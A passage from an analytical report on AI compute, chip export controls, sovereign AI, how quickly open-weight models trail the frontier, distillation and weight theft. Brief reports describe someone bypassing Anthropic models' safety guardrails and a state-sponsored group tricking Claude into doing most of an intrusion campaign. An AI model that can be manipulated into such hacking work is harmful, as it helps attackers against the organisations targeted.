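A training run uses a small share of a country's chips. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 1 percent of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. In theory, Horinger alone could do the same computation in 36 days if Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's. China therefore has enough hardware to train many good models, but much less for the experiments that come before a run and for serving users afterwards. Open weights ease the shortage for serving users, because anyone who downloads a Chinese model runs it on their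 own hardware.

Chinese companies have also trained their best models on American chips outside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for this. The distance to Beijing matters little, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre. ChinaTalk nevertheless doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. Chinese law is a more serious obstacle. It bars companies from moving private data out of the country, so they have to customise models for Chinese clients at home, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

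The scarcity of chips has also pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each one, as BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) describes. Some developers have trained their models on the outputs of American models.

A shortage of researchers is not the bottleneck either. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2022 and found that 47 percent of the top researchers had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18 percent in the United States. By then 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Many of the people building American models could therefore go home and work for a Chinese lab. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89 percent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, which they call a loss of talent. The figure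 counts only arrivals, so America's pool of researchers can keep growing if enough people stay or train there.

### Closing the routes to American chips

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that complied, and the US government tightened the rules again. The H20, which Nvidia sold in China until April 2025, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its unrestricted H200. These controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent the best chips in Malaysia.

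That changed on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 3 percent of what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipments.

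If the rule worked perfectly, China would lose more than a third of its compute by ChinaTalk's figures, or a little over a fifth by the Institute for Progress's figures for 2026. The loss for training could be greater, since the rented chips include some of the newest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, that these were vital for training Kimi K3, and the company has since dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. But companies can use intermediaries to hide their involvement, and the rule is only weeks old. Beijing has worsened the shortage by blocking imports from Nvidia and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

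Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit now is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects China's own memory production to grow quickly, but by 2028 Nvidia would still have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, giving it about 99 times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

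The Chinese government has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national grid of AI data centres, with 80 percent domestic chips and a target date of 2028 (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). At American prices, that would pay for almost eight gigawatts of capacity, about four times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chinese factories may not be able to make enough chips to fill the data centres.

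The Chinese government may also not be aiming for AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want to use AI as a practical tool. But Chinese companies can have different goals from the government. DeepSeek, for one, names AGI as its goal, and it needs only the government's tolerance to pursue it.

### What sovereign AI buys

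Many other governments now pay for "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI capacity under national control. Nvidia uses it for computing projects that governments outside the United States support to further their own interests. Sales to these projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies, not states, own most of them. In the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed investment. About 70 percent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American.

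The largest programmes would provide enough hardware for a frontier run. The table converts announced plans into H100-equivalents at 900 per megawatt, the ratio Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. The European Union has announced a number of processors rather than megawatts, so its figure is based on the assumption that each processor matches an Nvidia B200, or 2.5 H100s.

| Place | Announced capacity | H100-equivalents when complete | Domestic developers |
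|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each | 1.0–1.25 million | Mistral, with two models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt campus | 4.5 million | Makers of the open-weight Falcon models, none of them on that list |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.2 gigawatts | 2.0 million | Aramco, with one model above 10²⁵ FLOP; the state-backed company HUMAIN |

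One European gigafactory could repeat Grok 3's training run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two months. But the gigafactories are still plans, and the three leading labs each had more than a million H100-equivalents in use by December 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders one year would need 12 times the budget to match them two years later. European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

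The three also differ in staff. France has an experienced core, since Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. It may be able to meet Luan's rough standard of 10 to 30 people who can direct a frontier effort. The Gulf states can offer high pay, but their developers have less of a track record.

Britain has the researchers, but Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company that decides how much compute it gets. If the British government fell out with Google, it could try to keep the researchers, but they would need another source of compute for their experiments. South Korea's LG AI Research is a capable lab, though not a leading one. The country is also home to two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so it could disrupt other countries' projects more easily than it could lead the field.

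Japan and India have more modest aims. Japan is paying for selected models and computing capacity in case foreign supply fails. India supports models such as Sarvam, which works in Indian languages and is already used in health and education. Such spending can greatly benefit a country without bringing it closer to AGI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government can run existing models on its own hardware for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt one to a national language for less than $10 million.

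They conclude that no state apart from the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. France could probably train a model of 10²⁶ FLOP on American chips within a couple of years, and so could the Gulf states if they recruited the right people, but all of them would need Washington's continued permission. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips. China cannot replace the United States as a supplier for now, because Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad while it cannot meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

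### What a government can do to a lab

Governments own little of the world's AI compute, so a government that wanted AGI would have to work through companies. It could fund them, as China and the Gulf states do. A government that opposed AGI could order companies to stop.

The United States used that second power on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the safety guardrails and exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

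The order even covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted them and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. International users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. Legal commentators called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of a model's parameters. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

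The episode shows that the US government can halt the distribution of a frontier model within days. It is less clear whether the government could halt development, because the letter did not forbid Anthropic to train new models. But an order that bars foreign researchers from using their own lab's best model would slow most American labs. The government could also cut off a lab's computing power through the hyperscalers.

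Seizing a lab would be harder. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could grant that authority for AI, and Chinese leaders face fewer legal obstacles. A government that seized a lab would get the models and any chips the lab owned, but it could not easily make the researchers stay and do good work. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. A government would do better to keep the management and attach conditions to its contracts with the lab.

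After the June order, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Governments have the same motive to build their own AI, but matching OpenAI's late-2025 capacity alone would cost more than $70 billion, and AI hardware ages much faster than satellites.

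### More states could build the bomb than have it

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make them. A forecast that all of those countries would build the bomb would have been more than four times too high. Nearly all of those without nuclear weapons have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them. Inspectors check their nuclear material, and many rely on an ally's weapons for protection. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

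Most states without nuclear weapons could get them and choose not to. This is good evidence that capability alone does not predict what states will do, but it applies poorly to AI. Many states would like to have frontier AI and cannot build it, so almost no state's restraint has been tested. Giving up AGI would also be a greater sacrifice than giving up a weapon that governments hope never to use, because it might mean losing medicines, economic growth and military strength together.

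Nuclear programmes also begin with a government's decision. An AI company can start work on AGI without one, and the United States alone has several that are trying. Counting states therefore understates how many actors can independently decide to build AGI. It could also overstate how many governments can stop the leading labs, since the US government has authority over all three.

A nuclear bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a country that builds one late gets most of the deterrent effect. An AI system that was the world's best two years ago may be of little use against a newer one. But a state that obtains a strong model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, while each additional bomb requires more enriched uranium or plutonium.

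Inspectors can also count that material. AI chips are harder to monitor because they have many ordinary uses, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it trains a frontier model or serves advertisements. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye could see the cooling towers clearly in satellite images, but their highest estimate of the computing power inside was still almost four times their lowest.

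## How quickly can others catch up with the leaders?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight AI model (one that anyone can download) was about as capable as the best model on sale 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Open-weight models are the easiest followers to track, because their release dates are public and anyone can test them. Most of the strongest come from Chinese companies with much less compute than the American leaders, so their lag also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to make up for a shortage of chips.

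### Measuring the lag

Raschka measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by taking the best open-weight model's score on a given day and counting the days since a closed model on public sale first scored at least as well. On the day of the comparison, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out.

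A lag measured on a single date can therefore mislead. Lags at release have ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with no clear trend. Extrapolating is risky too. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* projected from an earlier narrowing that the gap would reach zero on that date, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days that day.

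Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measures the lag with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This test is lenient, and the average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* for June 2026 describes the change as a slight widening.

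The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on a version of the index built from hacking tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, which falls between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). The leaders had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

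A model that trails the leaders by only a few months can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. British and American evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a browser component. It never managed to run its own code on the target, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the evaluators' test on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 broke in completely once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

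### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks because they can see the questions. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Seventeen benchmarks is a small sample, but Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. In its trial of AI models on real office work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the leading closed models handled best.

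The choice of benchmark also matters. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on a different index from the same testing firm that Raschka used, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Comparisons over several years are harder, because old tests become too easy to separate good models from better ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses tests suited to each period and finds that no open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. By Raschka's measure, the same Llama model was only 71 days behind the frontier.

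All these comparisons start from the date a closed model went on sale. The lab may have had the model for months by then, so the comparisons may understate how far behind others are. They can also overstate it, because a company may sell access to a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights, so the company itself was only 52 days behind Fable 5.1.

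| Estimate | Date of the comparison | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
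| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The best open-weight models seem to trail the best models on sale by three to six months on familiar tasks, and by more on unfamiliar or very hard ones.

### A fixed capability gets cheaper

Followers can catch up because a given level of performance costs less to reach every year. Training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the start-up MosaicML said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of just over threefold a year.

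Two kinds of progress cause this. Better chips supply more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of the same arithmetic:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ converts dollars into compute and fₐ converts compute into performance. Both functions rise over time.

The cost of running a model at a given level of performance is falling even faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, as Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

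*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses the posted prices of 3,208 models and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens for each task, which cancelled out the lower price per token. Roodman asks what it costs to reach an old standard by the cheapest available means, which is closer to a follower's problem. But Zhu's results also show that price estimates can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out tests that models may have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of models but moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year.

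Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier run keeps rising, by as much as 3.5-fold a year. Reasoning models also make the best systems more expensive to use, because they do better the more they compute before answering, as the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains. Frontier costs rise even as efficiency improves because leaders spend the savings, and more, on models that nobody could build before.

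Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor gets more performance from its existing budget. Suppose efficiency triples in a year. A model that cost $90 million to train now costs $30 million, so companies that could not afford it last year can build one. But a leader that still spends $90 million keeps its lead, because it gets a model that would have cost $270 million the year before. If it also quadruples its budget, it gets one that would have cost more than $1 billion.

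Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees the performance effect in the market for finished models. Tabarrok thinks open-weight models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models also keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve them. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a small advantage can be worth a lot where AI systems compete directly, as in trading. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, because it has become large and well known.

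### Will weaker models converge with the best?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the ceiling applies much more widely, and that developers with small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the best. They start from a standard formula for how well a language model predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. No model can get a loss below 1.7, because text is never completely predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the remaining loss above 1.7, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking.

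Gundlach and colleagues then compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. For both, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware improves 1.4-fold. The meek developer's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. Putting those rates into the formula gives the following results.

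| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the difference in budgets keeps growing. The $113 trillion in the last row is impossible, since it is about a year's output of the whole world economy. But a leader that had to stop increasing its budget would lose its advantage even sooner. The timing is sensitive to the formula, and with an older estimate of how quickly returns diminish, the gap peaks after about ten years.

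At these growth rates, the meek developer would fall further behind in time even as its loss converges with the leader's. It would need 1.93 years to make the progress the leader makes in one, so it would match the leader's year-ten model more than nine years late. The argument is that this delay eventually stops mattering because the models will be so similar by then.

Whether the leader's advantage stops mattering depends on how much small differences in loss affect performance. Small differences matter more on long tasks. If one model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and another 99 percent, their chances of completing 100 steps without an error are 13 and 37 percent. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task needs several correct answers in a row. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic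 data, which let models go beyond imitating human text and account for much of recent progress.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up that shares authors with the original, attributes convergence to the use of a bounded measure. The leader nears the bound first and then has little left to gain. On an unbounded measure, the gap may not close. If ability rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute, the gap widens for as long as the leader outspends the follower. AGI is probably not close to a ceiling on useful ability, since people would value an AI system that does much better than a person.

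The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had rapidly closed in on the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But such models may come from companies that spent heavily on training. When the researchers used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap between small and large models appeared constant or growing.

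Even complete convergence would not guarantee many builders. In one of the four scenarios in *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), AI is like crude oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but takes an enormous company to extract. Buyers could easily switch between models, but newcomers still couldn't afford to make one.

### How many months a compute gap is worth

A gap in compute converts into a delay by a simple formula. If the leader has k times the follower's compute, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

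lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If training costs fall threefold a year, a follower with a fixed budget one tenth of the leader's lags by ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If the follower also quadruples its budget every year, as Anthropic has been doing with its compute spending, its effective compute grows 3 × 4 = 12-fold a year, and the lag falls to ln 10 ÷ ln 12, or about 11 months.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag with a fixed budget (g = 3) | Lag with a budget that quadruples yearly (g = 12) |
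|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 year | 5 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 11 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 22 months |

If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it will be about 180 times its old level by the time the follower with the fixed budget reaches that old level. A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the whole field is progressing. In a slower field, the same tenfold gap would take longer to close, even though the follower would be no further behind in ability.

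Tenfold is a cautious estimate of the compute gap, since Anthropic alone outspent MiniMax and Z.ai combined by more than that. At 12-fold annual growth, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of about 11 months, but the observed lag is much shorter. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.3 times, so followers seem to be gaining an extra factor of about four from some other source. Poor measurement may explain much of this factor, because the lag on private benchmarks is eight to ten months. That corresponds to a gap of five to eight times, which leaves a factor of less than two to explain.

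The discrepancy is bigger for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculatively puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capability index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5 in under six months with about one eleventh of the compute. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, ordinary progress over that time explains only a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of about seven unexplained. Some leaders also use compute wastefully, which makes them easier to catch. Grok 4 scored 147 after a training run that Epoch AI speculatively puts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5.

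### Learning from the leaders

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI asked how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Any method has to help the follower more than the leader, because one that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the gap unchanged.

It is unclear whether inventing better methods helps others catch up with the leaders. A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to economise, and DeepSeek has developed ways to use less memory and simplify reinforcement learning. A lab with small training runs can also take more risks with untried methods, since a failure costs it less. But the leaders can run more experiments, pay higher salaries and test whether an idea works at scale. Some inventions also save a larger share of compute in larger runs. The transformer (the network design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning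 models all came from Google or OpenAI.

Copying what others have invented is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, several labs followed within months, some using several times less compute. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after the o1 preview, which is the lag Raschka gives.

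Staff who change employers spread unpublished knowledge in both directions. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for instance, but the leaders also recruit from smaller labs and universities. The leaders can also read every paper and download every model that their followers publish. Copying takes time, too. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, training a model with it might take another three months, during which the leaders would keep improving. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods alone could offset a tenfold gap.

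### Distillation

A follower can also send a leader's finished model many questions, collect the answers, often with the reasoning steps, and train its own model to produce similar text. People now call this distillation. In the original form of distillation, a model learns from the probability that another model assigns to every possible next token, but customers who pay for access usually see only the text.

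In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, when about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Distillation favours followers because a leader has no stronger public model to learn from.

DeepSeek tested how much of R1's ability other models gain when trained on its outputs. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models this way and tested them on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH and the harder AIME, and on the science exam GPQA Diamond.

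| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but falls far behind on the two harder tests. The smallest student scores little better than random guessing on the four-option science exam. Distillation therefore saves a follower much more compute if it wants one narrow skill than if it wants all of them. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced pretraining compute more than a hundredfold for MATH but only several-fold for the science exam.

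Evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though other improvements contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled, are probably several times smaller than the originals. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling facts.

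Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This fits the calculation above, in which followers gain a factor of about four on general benchmarks and a single model gained about seven. The fit is loose because distilled models tend to do better on well-known tests than in general use, so distillation could be both raising followers' real ability and exaggerating it. Followers also still need to do their own reinforcement learning, because a model can learn from copied answers what success looks like but gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

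### Open release and theft

Publishing a model's weights removes the cost of training for everyone else. Pilz and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible. A lab short of compute may still have reason to publish. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its chips. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights let the model spread on other companies' hardware. Rival developers can then study, adapt or distil from the model without asking permission.

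Theft can have the same result. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second could transmit that in under 40 minutes. Large models are harder to steal than documents, but they fit on a single disk. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

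Lags between publicly released models don't show how quickly a well-organised intelligence service could catch up, because it could steal an unreleased model more advanced than any that customers can buy. AI is also reducing the human work needed for such attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that in 2025 tricked Claude into doing 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

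Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, but the weights don't show them how to make the next one. The training recipe, the data and the record of failed experiments could be worth more than the weights to a rival with plenty of chips. An employee can take some of these without copying a model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies.

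### What would lengthen the lag

If labs kept their best models to themselves, followers could not distil from those models or study how they behave, and could copy only weaker ones. The measured lag would not reflect this, because it compares only publicly available models. Some labs already restrict access temporarily. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners 13 days before its public release, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations.

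*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had made it pointless to hold back a model for its hacking ability. That seems premature, because Mythos reached 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in April, and six months later the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was still at 160. But GLM-5.3 was dangerous even without matching Mythos. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering fixes that had not yet reached users. Holding back Mythos gave defenders several months in which they needed to fix their software.

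Withholding a model also deprives the lab of sales revenue, which pays for much of its compute. A lab that expects rivals to catch up in four months has a strong reason to sell its model while it is still the best. That could change if AI systems became so useful for research that a lab gained more from using its best model internally than from selling it.

Leaders may also learn things from their customers that followers cannot copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed labs could pull clearly ahead in reinforcement learning on user feedback. When an agent does a job on the lab's own servers, the lab can see whether the customer accepted the work and use that to train the next model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually sends nothing back to the developer. The post also predicts that the best closed models will keep opening up more valuable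 tasks, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up".

A growing difference in compute would lengthen the lag more predictably. Suppose the leaders quadruple their compute each year, but American export controls limit a Chinese follower to doubling its own. If efficiency still triples each year, the follower's effective compute grows sixfold a year, so a tenfold gap puts it 15 months behind if it copies nothing from the leaders. After two years the gap has grown to fortyfold, which puts it about 25 months behind. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026, which would explain the fairly steady lag, but that the compute gap could widen over the next few years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

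The open-weight lag also depends on whether a few companies remain willing to publish their models' weights. Meta championed open weights in 2024 but then moved towards closed models, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu went from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. If the strongest Chinese labs stopped publishing, they would stay as close to the leaders as before, but everyone who relies on downloading a model would be further behind. The best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, nearly twice as long as Kimi.

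## Could a small group or one person do it?

Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs at least $100 million, so no ordinary individual and few small groups can train a frontier model today. But some writers on AI risk argue that soon after one developer can build AGI, almost anyone will be able to.

### The case for "almost anyone"

The argument has three premises. The price of compute is falling. AI methods are hard to discover but simple to use afterwards, so they spread fast. Much of the know-how for AGI is already widespread. If all three are true, people outside the leading labs only have to wait until they can afford enough compute. Theft, distillation and staff who change jobs would shorten the wait, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

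The claim about know-how is that many experts can already see the range of designs that might work, not that anyone has a finished recipe. Continual learning, for example, might come from some mix of known techniques, such as a memory that the model can write to and search, summaries of its own earlier work, and occasional retraining on its history. Finding the right mix takes experiments, which require compute. On this view, the main things competent engineers around the world lack are chips and the intention to build AGI. Even if every clever idea failed, someone could imitate evolution by letting simple programs compete in a huge simulated world. The code would be short, and a few more decades of falling compute prices might make it affordable to run.

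Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, jokingly proposed a version of Moore's law: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. At that rate, the minimum would take 90 years to fall from 160 to 100. For most clever people who wanted to build AGI, lack of money would also be a much bigger obstacle than lack of intelligence.

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) described a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. This is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build. Large organisations were making most of the progress in 2020, but small teams were close behind with far fewer resources. Bergal doubted that the large organisations could protect their software from determined thieves, and thought they had strong reasons to keep publishing, because secrecy makes recruiting harder.

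The leading labs have since become much more secretive about their largest models, but followers have stayed close. The close followers are companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, though, so their success doesn't show that just anyone could do it.

### How long would a small group have to wait?

The program nanochat illustrates what individuals can now afford. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares it with GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen almost 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

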